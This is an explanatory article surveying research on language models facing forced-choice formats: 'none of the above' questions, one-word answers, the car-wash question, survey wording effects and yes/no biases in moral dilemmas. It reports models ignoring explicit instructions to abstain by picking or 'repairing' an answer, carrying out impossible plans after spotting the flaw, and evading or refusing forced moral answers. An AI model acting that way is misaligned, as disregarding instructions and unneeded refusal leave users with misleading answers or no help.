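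The models averaged 73.8% on the original questions and 35.0% when "none of the above" was correct. Tam and colleagues summarize the loss as 30 to 50%, though some models fall outside this range. DeepSeek-V3 lost 25 percentage points, from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Claude 3 Haiku lost 60, from 80.2% to 20.6%. When the phrase replaced a wrong option, the average fell only to 67.4%, so its presence alone was not the main problem. The models reasoned step by step before answering, so the ban on explanations that held GPT-4o back on the sums can't explain this result.

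The loss varied widely by subject, with the smallest in mathematics and one of the largest in business ethics. In mathematics a model can calculate the answer and see that it is missing. In ethics it has to compare options that may all be partly right, and "none of the above" is correct only if every one of them is clearly wrong. The researchers tried to exclude questions where this was doubtful. For instance, once "a fetus" is removed from the options, "an embryo" becomes a defensible answer. They used GPT-4o for most of this sorting, and it agreed with human reviewers on 72.4% of a sample of 200 questions. Some of the errors in subjects like ethics may therefore be reasonable answers to questions whose marked answer is doubtful.

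*None of the Above, Less of the Right* draws parallels between human and model performance, using human figures from earlier research on exams. The main comparison is with a 2014 experiment by DiBattista and two co-authors, in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer. The models' average fell by 39 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the students. The students and the models answered different questions under different conditions, so these figures don't show that models are twice as sensitive, but they do show that this kind of question is harder for people too.

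*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that a model picks whichever option seems least wrong, without deciding that it is right, which may explain why models avoid "none of the above". This method would work well on normal exams but fail when every specific option is wrong. Consistent with this idea, models that answered questions about videos in *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) stayed about as confident after the right option was removed, and they gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B chose a correct "none of the above" only 3.2% of the time on one set of questions, and mostly picked the name of something well known instead. The near-random choices between wrong sums fit the idea less well, because a model that picks the least wrong number should have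 preferred the one closer to the correct sum.

Training can change this habit. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with "none of the above" as an option, including pairs of right and wrong responses. The model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Some of the improvement therefore came from choosing "none" more often, whether or not it was right. The untrained model was biased against "none", which helped it when "none" was wrong because it could in effect ignore one option.

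### Models from 2026

Newer models do much better when the prompt explicitly allows them to decline. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from 1,118 math questions that originally had ten options. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1, and "ABSTAIN" earned 0. The prompt also included an instruction to abstain if none of the choices was correct. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option in 11.6% of its answers, Gemini 3.0 Flash in 9.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 20.7%.

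Lack of knowledge explains little of this. Kim and Jung also looked only at the questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs with the right option present. On those, the rates were 10.2% for GPT-5, 9.1% for Gemini and 19.4% for Claude. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points had almost no effect on the six models they tried. The wording of the permission mattered much more, as these rates of wrong choices on the same kind of reliably solved questions show:

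| Model | Told only to maximize the expected score | Told to abstain if unsure | Told to abstain if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |

The middle column makes sense if the models had calculated the right answer and were certain of it, because "abstain if unsure" doesn't cover the case where that answer is missing from the options. Naming the exact problem helped most, as it had with Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier.

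Models also handle these questions better in mathematics than in other subjects. On 340 MMLU questions from several subjects, taken from Góral and colleagues' set, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time despite the same explicit permission. Kim and Jung caution that the two sets differ in size and number of options, but Tam and colleagues found a difference in the same direction.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tested models on questions about long passages. They put the options for five questions into one shared list, deleted two of the right answers, and let the model answer "none" for any question. When the right answer had been deleted, Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose one of the remaining options 16.7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so 69.8% of the time, and seven of the eight open-weight models did so 87 to 100% of the time.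 Reasoning mode was off or at its lowest setting, so the rates may be lower for models that reason more before answering.

In a second format, each question had its own short list with "none of these" printed as an option. Every model gave fewer false answers, and the open-weight models' rates fell to between 34% and 56%. The printed option may not explain all of the improvement, because the shared list in the first format was also much longer. Ten of the eleven models also declined more questions that did have a right answer, a side effect like the one in Tam and colleagues' training experiment. Gemini 3.6 Flash declined 27.0% of these questions, up from 14.4%.

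In two examples from Kim and Jung, GPT-5 mini noticed that no option was correct but still chose one. It calculated that an infinite sum was about 1.582, noted that the closest option was 1.618, and chose that. On a question about graphs, it found the correct answer, 3, and noted that 3 was not an option. It then recalled a better-known problem whose answer is 6, concluded that this must have been the intended question, and chose 6. The reasoning model in the infertile-rabbit puzzle made the same kind of switch.

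A student who suspects a misprint in an exam might also guess what the examiner meant, and on a real exam that could be the best strategy. But here the prompt told the model to abstain in such cases, so it was a mistake to repair the question instead. Neither Kim and Jung nor Eltahir and colleagues gave their prompts to people, so it is unknown how many people would also repair the question.

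## Everyday questions limited to one word or two choices

Chat models also go wrong on everyday questions that, unlike the trick sums, have a right answer within the rules. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects several examples. When told to answer the title question with a single word, the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 answered "Yes", although the correct answer, "No", is also a single word.

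GPT-4.1 handled other undated questions the same way. It answered "Yes" when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. It gave "Enslaved" as the social status of the Black population in Alabama in June, and "Adolf Hitler" as the ruler of Germany on 7 December. The model usually assigned these answers a probability close to 100%.

### Which December?

People fill in a missing year from the tense and the current date. "What did we do in December?" is about last December, and "What are we doing in December?" is about the coming one. By this rule, someone who asked the Obama question in 2025 meant December 2024, so the answer is no.

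But the rule doesn't apply to some famous dates. A commenter on the post gave the example "Who attacked America on September 11th?", which hardly anyone would think is about last year. Another commenter read the title as a question about December 2016, Obama's last December in office, and expected an argument that an outgoing president isn't really "serving".

The post's author calls it "relatively low-effort", ran few systematic tests, and assumed how people would answer without collecting any answers. That assumption is safe for the question about mammoths but less safe for the one about Obama, since the commenter who thought of 2016 might have said yes.

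The models also lacked the current date, which people know. The author tested them without a system prompt, the text that a chat app places before the user's message. In the Claude app this text includes the date, and a commenter who used the app could not reproduce the odd answers with Claude Sonnet 4. But the missing date can't be the whole explanation, because mammoths were extinct last December no matter what year it is now.

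When asked whether the people ruling Germany on 7 December were Nazis, GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100%, but for 12 December the probability was 20%. The author offers two explanations, both based on Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. The model may have guessed that the user meant 1941 and forgot to write the year, much as people assume 2001 when they hear "September 11th". Or the date may have triggered a learned association with the war. Both explanations predict the same drop, so the result doesn't show which is right. The results for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning complicate both explanations, because it gave "yes" about 50% for 7 and 12 December and much less for 4 December.

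Another commenter suggested that the one-word limit contributes to the misreading. Short questions with strict answer formats are common in exams, and in a history exam "Germany" and "7 December" would point to Hitler. The commenter found that GPT-5's written reasoning treated the Alabama question as a test item with some context missing. This is a guess from one example, but it would explain why a model looks for a historical period when a person would think of last June.

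### What a single word hides

When the Alabama question was limited to one sentence instead of one word, GPT-4.1 still answered about the past, so the one-word limit was not the only cause of the misreading. But the model now usually stated its assumption, with phrases such as "during the era of segregation". A user who reads that can see what went wrong and ask again, but can't tell from "Enslaved" which period the model assumed.

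The limit also seems to have changed the assumed period. "Enslaved" fits Alabama before 1865, while the sentences were about the segregation laws that came later. Even the longer answers could mislead. One began with "In June" and then described discrimination in general, which wrongly implied that the month was relevant.

A one-word limit makes it hard, but not impossible, to ask a question back. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was much more likely than GPT-4.1 to flag an unclear question by replying "Unclear" or "Year?". A yes-or-no rule would have ruled out both replies.

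In the one case the author describes in detail, having time to reason did not correct the misreading. Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether the mammoth question was about a particular December, then decided it was about whether the species had ever lived through one, and answered "Yes". When challenged, it suggested that the user might mean the final December before mammoths died out, but it never considered the most recent December.

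### Walk or drive to the car wash

Both people and language models have answered a question from February 2026. A user of the social network Mastodon gave four chat assistants the prompt "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away", followed by "Should I walk or drive?" Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

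Soon afterwards, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich tried the same wording on the models through Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a field with its reasoning. On a single call, 11 models chose "drive", the right answer. When Wunderlich ran every model ten more times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. Across these 530 runs, the models chose "drive" 20% of the time.

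The survey company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same question and the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better. Wunderlich compares the average person to GPT-5, which was right in seven runs out of ten. The two figures measure different things, because GPT-5 changed its answer between runs, whereas each person answered once and most who chose "drive" would presumably choose it again.

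People and models got the same wording and options, which is better than in most such comparisons. However, people had only two buttons and nowhere to write a reason. They were also using mobile apps that let them answer survey questions instead of watching ads, and they gained nothing by being right. If everyone who read the question chose "drive" and the rest clicked at random, half of the random clicks would be "walk", so 57% of participants would have had to click at random for "walk" to reach 28.5%. That seems too many, given that Webson and colleagues dropped only 16% of their responses for rushing. Unless careless users mostly tapped the same button, a fair number of people probably read the question and chose "walk".

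Some of them may have had a reason to answer "walk". *The Car Wash Test*, a blog post about the question, says a listener normally assumes that the user is with the car, the car can be driven, and the user wants it washed at that car wash. Under these assumptions, the answer is "drive". But listeners also assume that people don't ask questions with obvious answers, so if someone seriously asks whether to walk, perhaps the car is already at the car wash. In felix089's forum thread *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, several commenters said they would ask for clarification. Another pointed out that at many car washes you first have to get out and pay at a desk.

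A few models gave a similar reason. In Opper's *10x run results*, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged that the car would have to be driven there for the wash, but added that "for the initial trip to assess or pay, walking makes sense". Most reasons were about fuel, exercise and the short distance. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that walking would let the user "easily transport your car".

### Room to reason

Writing in the reasoning field could have helped the models notice the problem, but Wunderlich does not specify whether they filled it in before or after choosing. If they chose first, the field contains a justification written too late to change the answer. He also left every model on its default settings, which may have affected the results. GPT-5.2 was wrong in all ten of his runs, but a commenter in felix089's thread turned on its reasoning mode and got ten correct answers out of ten.

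Horrocks found the same pattern in other OpenAI models when he tested chat apps in May 2026. For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, he used a slightly different wording, allowed free-form answers and usually ran each setting once. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in the same words. With reasoning on, all but GPT-5.4 answered correctly. But Qwen3.6-Plus failed with or without reasoning. In an April run, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and switched to "walk".

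Telling a model how to reason can also help, but it may help less within a long prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "drive" in 100 out of 100 runs when the only addition was instructions for structured reasoning. When the same instructions were part of a long prompt from a commercial product, the model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one version and 6 of 20 with another. Only two of those six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be there.

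To see what models favor with no reasoning at all, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the probability of "walk" and "drive" as the immediate answer in seven open-weight models. They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is close. For each distance they calculated a score:

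score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A positive score means the model prefers walking. If a model fully took the car into account, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. But as the distance grew, the scores for the car wash and the coffee shop fell in much the same way, with the car wash always somewhat lower. Six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 meters and didn't switch to driving until somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. So the models treated the need for the car as just one consideration to weigh against the distance.

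The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. But it only weakly preferred walking to the coffee shop even when it was 10 meters away, so a small shift toward driving was enough to change its answer.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can get the car-wash question right without treating the car as essential, as GPT-OSS-120B did. Perplexity's Sonar also did this in Wunderlich's single run, but with stranger reasoning. It chose "drive" because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

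Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 scenarios in two versions that differ in one small detail. In one version, an unstated requirement rules out the easy option, as when the user has to move a couch that is too heavy to carry. In the other, the couch is a lamp and the requirement disappears. The team calls the difference between the two versions selectivity:

selectivity = (share choosing the cautious option when the requirement applies) − (share choosing it when the requirement does not apply)

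A model scores 0 if it always chooses the cautious option, such as driving, and 1 if it chooses that option only when necessary. The table shows results for five of the ten models, which the team tested in July 2026. The first column of figures covers the 16 scenarios that, like the car wash, require an object to be at the destination.

| Respondent | Cautious option when an object must be there | Cautious option when any requirement applies | Cautious option when none applies | Selectivity |
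|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28% | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | not reported | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it applied requirements that weren't there almost twice as often as people did. GPT-5.4 made both errors and got about half of the car-wash type of question wrong.

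The human figures are much higher than Rapidata's 71.5%, but they come from 22 trained raters who earned $35 an hour and judged many different scenarios. The team also kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed, and this selection raised the figures.

Li and colleagues tried three general prompts, including "Think step by step", on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. The result may understate the value of reasoning. The models had to answer in the first line of the reply, so any step-by-step work outside hidden reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

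Newer models do better on the original question, but not all of them pass. In one undated Opper poll, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered "drive". In another, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models said "walk" and 12 said "drive". None of these tests includes GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

The question is now so well known that a model may have memorized the answer, so less famous versions are a better test. When Li and colleagues asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the ten models chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

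### Room to object

The 22 raters could in effect ask where the car was by answering "both", "depends" or "neither", but Rapidata's participants and the models in Li and colleagues' test could not. A forced choice may therefore hide sensible objections, but it doesn't explain most of the models' wrong answers. In Horrocks's test, the models could write whatever they liked, and 21 of 51 answers were still wrong. Mistral Medium 3.5 asked four clarifying questions in its research mode, which Horrocks did not count as correct.

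Free answers also show whether a model noticed the problem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests for plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with added numbers that invite a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to make a plan in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. The team kept requests that a strong model had already failed, so these rates don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

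GLM-5.1 recognized the problem and declined in 27.1% of cases. In another 44.0%, it recognized the problem but carried out the request anyway. Wu and colleagues found that models could often supply the relevant fact when asked about it without the misleading task. With the trick sums, removing the limit on the reply was enough to bring out most of one model's objections, but GLM-5.1 had no such limit and still often carried out the request.

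## Survey and moral questions with fixed answer options

Survey questions about politics or family life have no right answer, so researchers can't detect a bad format by counting mistakes, as they can with the trick sums or the car wash. Instead, they write two versions of a question that should get the same answers and give each version to a random half of the sample. If the two halves' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is the cause.

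Giving people a fixed list of answers can change their responses substantially. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. The economy was named by 35% of those who answered in their own words and 58% of those who heard a list of five issues. People who heard the list could still give a different answer, but only 8% did, compared with 43% of those who answered without it.

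### Five changes of format

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), collected five changes that earlier research had found to shift people's answers.

| Change | Example | Usual effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the options | "Essential" comes last instead of first | In written surveys, options near the top gain |
| Add "don't know" | An extra option below a five-point scale | People without an opinion leave the middle option |
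| Remove the middle option | "Kept about as is" disappears from a question on military spending | People move to "somewhat", not to "a great deal" |
| Replace "allow" with "forbid" | "Should this be forbidden?" | People refuse to allow things more readily than they forbid them |
| Ask for agreement | "Wouldn't you agree that...?" | More people agree |

The direction of an effect can depend on the setting. On the telephone, people tend to choose options they heard late in the list, and they agree more readily when an interviewer is present. Most of the effects are modest. Across 21 surveys, Pew Research Center (2019) found an average order effect of 3 percentage points for questions that let people tick several options, though it also reported an effect of 15 points for one list of traits. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for acquiescence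 bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts.

### Nine models from 2023

Tjuatja and colleagues wanted to know whether the same changes would shift language models. They took questions from Pew's surveys, wrote a second version of each, and put both versions to each model until they had 50 usable answers per version. One original question asked whether the United States was "more united" or "more divided" than before the coronavirus outbreak. The new version began with "Wouldn't you agree" and mentioned only the first possibility, that the country had become more united, with yes and no as the options. The measure is a subtraction:

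shift = (% answering "yes" to the new version) − (% answering "more united" to the original)

If a model chose "more united" 20 times out of 50 and "yes" 26 times, the shift would be 12 points. The expected shift in people is about 10 points. The average shift over 176 questions of this type was 7.3 points for the base model Llama 2 70B, 11.1 for its chat version and 5.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but −11.9 for Llama 2 13B.

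Several models therefore look fairly similar to people on this one change, but less so across all five. The next table shows how many of the changes moved each model's answers by a statistically reliable amount, and in which direction.

| Model | Same direction as people | Opposite direction | No reliable shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 2 | 3 | 0 |
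| Llama 2 70B, base | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Solar (Llama 2 70B with instruction tuning only) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The team concludes that training on human preferences makes models less sensitive to these changes. That holds for the two smaller pairs of Llama models. At 70 billion parameters the difference is small, and the chat version's answers shifted more than the base model's when a question was phrased as a request for agreement or its middle option was removed.

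The base models' extra shifts were not always human-like either. All three moved by 42 to 60 points in the wrong direction on the "allow" and "forbid" questions. The questions' wording may partly explain this. In the example pair that Tjuatja and colleagues print, one version describes voting as "a privilege that comes with responsibilities" and the other as "a fundamental right". A respondent could answer those differently even if the word "forbidden" had no effect.

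As a control, the team made changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding typing errors and rearranging letters inside words. Earlier research suggests that people can understand text despite such errors, but every model's answers shifted reliably on at least some of the questions. The most striking case was GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers moved by 5.5 points when the question asked for agreement and by 28.7 points on the same set of questions when letters were rearranged in one particular way. Its small shift in the human direction is therefore weak evidence that it answers as people do. Chat models were usually more sensitive to these errors than base models.

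People with firm opinions are also harder to sway by wording. To look for this in models, the team measured how evenly a model's answers were spread over the options:

uncertainty = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all options) ÷ log₂ n

Here p is the share of answers that went to an option and n is the number of options. The result is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it chooses every option equally often. This uncertainty was not consistently linked to the size of the shifts. The two GPT-3.5 models matched Pew's respondents about equally well on the original questions but reacted quite differently to the rewordings, so reproducing the public's opinions didn't guarantee human-like shifts.

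These results have two weaknesses. Tjuatja and colleagues did not ask people the altered questions, so they could compare only the direction of a shift with older research, not its size. They also discarded every reply that wasn't one of the permitted letters. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed at most about 100 attempts for every 50 usable answers, but Llama 2 7B, the smallest base model, needed about 7,000, so its supposed opinions come from less than 1% of its replies.

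### Is there a bias toward "no"?

Answer format also affects models newer than the 2023 ones. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer options moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is far more than the order effect Pew typically finds in people, although the two measures differ.

Braun tested five newer models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, for acquiescence. One objection to the earlier experiment was that a "yes" or "no" to "Wouldn't you agree" can be ambiguous because the question is negative. Braun used plainer wordings for questions about legal texts, such as whether a sentence is a definition. The neutral version named two options. Other versions turned the first option into a yes-or-no question, asked "Do you agree?", or asked "Do you disagree?" These questions have right answers, unlike Pew's, but rewording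 them still shouldn't change the reply.

In English, all five models rejected the first option more often when it was asked as a yes-or-no question, with rejections rising by 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that the models lean toward the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The part about disagreement is doubtful. Braun compares "no" answers to "Do you disagree?" with the number of times a model chose the second option in the neutral version. But someone who does not disagree is accepting the first option. A more direct check is to set the "agree" and "disagree" versions side by side. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of them, so the two shares of "yes" should add up to 100%. Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions give these shares:

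| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

On this check, four of the models said "yes" too often and GPT-4o was close to consistent. Rejections did increase when Braun replaced the neutral question, but this could be because the models favored the option named first, which in the neutral version was always the one that later became "yes". The data show that wording matters a great deal, but not that the models have a general bias toward "no".

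*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong leanings in current models too, including reasoning models, some toward "yes" and others toward "no". A result from one model may therefore not hold for another.

### Moral advice that changes with the question

The best-known evidence for a bias toward "no" comes from moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether a household should save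 water in a drought.

In the moral dilemmas, the models favored inaction more than people did. Psychologists call this preference omission bias, and people have it too. The models preferred to do nothing whether or not the action would break a moral rule. They were also more altruistic than people in the conflicts over the common good.

A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas to see whether the answers would hold. A third, with 491, used everyday situations adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where users ask strangers to judge their behavior. *404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No** illustrates the rewording with a user who is on an important call while a roommate has a serious problem:

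| Question | What "no" recommends |
|---|---|
| Do you leave the meeting to go and help? | Stay in the meeting |
| Do you stay in the meeting rather than help? | Leave and help |

A model that answers "no" to both has given opposite advice about the same evening, and a user who asks only once can't notice this. On the everyday dilemmas, the change in wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. Even the least sensitive model was about twice as sensitive to the wording as people were.

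The rewording also helps to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for "no". Both lead to "no" when the question is about leaving, but they conflict when it is about staying. Suppose a model's answers favor staying 80% of the time when the question is about leaving and 40% when it is about staying. The average preference for staying is 60%, and the 40-point difference comes from the wording.

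Both effects appeared. The models chose to help others 99.25% of the time on average when helping required no action, and about half the time when it required action. People chose to help about half the time in both cases.

Some of the preference for inaction could reflect the models' role. Cheung and colleagues asked the models to advise on people's decisions or to imitate those decisions, and an adviser who knows a situation only from a short description has some reason to be cautious. Caution can't explain the effect of rewording, though, because it should favor the same course of action under both wordings. In an earlier version of their abstract, Cheung and colleagues name GPT-4o as an exception to the bias toward "no".

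To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version preferred both inaction and "no". The base model didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned (trained further) on data from psychology experiments. They infer that the biases probably come from fine-tuning the base model for use as a chatbot. Centaur was also fine-tuned, so fine-tuning alone does not seem to produce the biases.

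Maier, one of the three researchers, told Dolan that the biases arose from training the model toward what the company and its users considered good behavior. This might happen if raters who prefer cautious replies to risky requests reward "no" fairly often, and the habit spreads to questions where "no" is the riskier advice. The comparison doesn't test this explanation, and it covers only one family of models. As in the Llama 2 results, though, the chat model had acquired sensitivities that the base model lacked or had to a smaller degree.

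### What a "yes" or "no" combines

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices on moral questions shifted when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments therefore do not hold.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate three possible reasons for a model to answer "no". It could be rejecting the proposal, favoring the word "no", or favoring the place where "no" appears in the prompt. Comparing "Do you approve?" with "Do you oppose?" can't tell these apart, so Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, and in other prompts replaced both words with neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment collected 1.35 million replies to 20 dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models,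 some of them at several reasoning settings.

For the yes-or-no prompts, the basic measure is the gap between two shares:

gap = (share endorsing a course when "yes" endorses it) − (share endorsing it when "no" endorses it)

A consistent model has a gap of 0. A model that always says "no" has a gap of −1. Huang then split the gap in two:

word effect = (gap with "yes" printed first + gap with "no" printed first) ÷ 2

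position effect = (gap with "yes" printed first − gap with "no" printed first) ÷ 2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a gap of −0.91 when "yes" came first, the largest in the experiment. Its word effect was −0.70, a strong tendency to choose "no", and its position effect was −0.21, a weaker tendency to choose the last option. These figures imply a gap of −0.49 when "no" came first, so swapping the two words nearly halved the apparent bias. Huang had fewer usable replies than planned for this model, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction.

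With neutral labels, Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no tendency to accept or reject whatever the question proposed, so its bias came mostly from the answer word and its position. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Its yes-or-no gap was only −0.08, which could be chance, so a researcher who compared "approve" with "oppose" would have judged it consistent. But with neutral labels, it had a bias of +0.42 toward affirming the question, whether the question asked about approval or opposition. A bias against the word "yes" may have canceled this in the ordinary format.

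Reasoning helped some models more than others. It moved Sonnet 4.5's gap 0.70 closer to zero, and Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had only small effects of every kind. In GPT-5.6 Luna, the tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22 as the reasoning setting rose. A low setting doesn't guarantee written reasoning, since Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no intermediate steps in 99.1% of its replies at low effort.

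### When a format decides the answer

Whether a forced answer reveals a view or creates one depends partly on how settled the view is. To estimate this separately from yes-or-no answers, Huang asked each model to rate how acceptable the two courses of action were, using 24 combinations of scale and wording. Subtracting one rating from the other gives a leaning, θ, between −1 and 1. A simple equation then predicts how often the model endorses a course under two opposite formats:

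share endorsing the course = σ((θ ± m) ÷ s)

The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The strength of the format's pull is m, with a plus sign for one format and a minus sign for the other. The value s describes how gradually the model moves from rejecting a course of action to endorsing it.

A model with m and s both at 0.2 and no leaning (θ = 0) endorses the course 73% of the time under one format and 27% under the other, so the format determines the majority answer. If its leaning is strong (θ = 0.8), the shares are 99% and 95%, and the format hardly matters. Huang found this pattern in the real data, where the gap between formats was large when a model was nearly indifferent and small when it had a clear leaning. Rewording a question similarly has little effect on people's answers when their opinions are firm, although Tjuatja and colleagues had found no such regularity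 in the 2023 models.

This also means that a set of easy dilemmas can make a biased model look reliable. Gemini 3 Flash had a small overall gap partly because only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main comparison were close calls for it. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning still had a small gap even though 17 of the 18 were close calls, which is much better evidence of consistency.

### Models that decline to choose

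A model may also have no view, or prefer not to give one. Survey respondents can usually skip a question, and Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports that they skip open questions more often than closed ones. A list of options makes answering easier, so presumably some people answer who would otherwise have skipped the question.

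Chat models sometimes decline to answer even when instructed not to. Tjuatja and colleagues had hoped to include GPT-4 in their survey experiment, but on average only about 21 of its 50 replies to a question were valid letters. It never gave a valid letter for nearly a quarter of the questions. Its replies tended to begin with "As a language model" or "This is subjective". GPT-3.5 gave about 48 valid letters out of 50.

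Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, counted such replies instead of discarding them. They used two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it. In each prompt, they named the dilemma, asked "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?", and required an answer of only yes or no, plus the number of deaths. Each model answered each prompt 1,000 times.

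| Model and dilemma | Yes | No | Evasion | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| o1-mini, trolley | 99.2% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

The evasive replies described the complexity of moral choices without giving an answer. Pfeffer and colleagues point out that this may be a fair response to a hard question rather than a fault. The outright refusals probably came from restrictions on violent content, which would explain why o1-mini refused to discuss pushing a man far more often than pulling a lever.

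How researchers treat refusals can change the result. Leaving them out raises o1-mini's share of "yes" on the footbridge dilemma from 40% to 60%. Pfeffer and colleagues interpret the difference between the models as a shift toward utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the best overall outcome. But they used only one wording per dilemma, so GPT-4o's 89% "no" could reflect an objection to pushing someone, a preference for inaction or a bias toward the word "no". Only a reversed question could separate the word bias from the other two explanations.

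Other researchers press the model to choose. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same dilemmas, options and rating scales that people had received in earlier studies. When a model replied that it had no personal feelings or moral preferences, the researchers sent a standard follow-up message asking it to pick one anyway. This produces a complete set of answers to compare with people's. But the first reply was also an answer, and the comparison doesn't distinguish a model that chose only under pressure from one that chose at once.

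### The same dilemmas in free text

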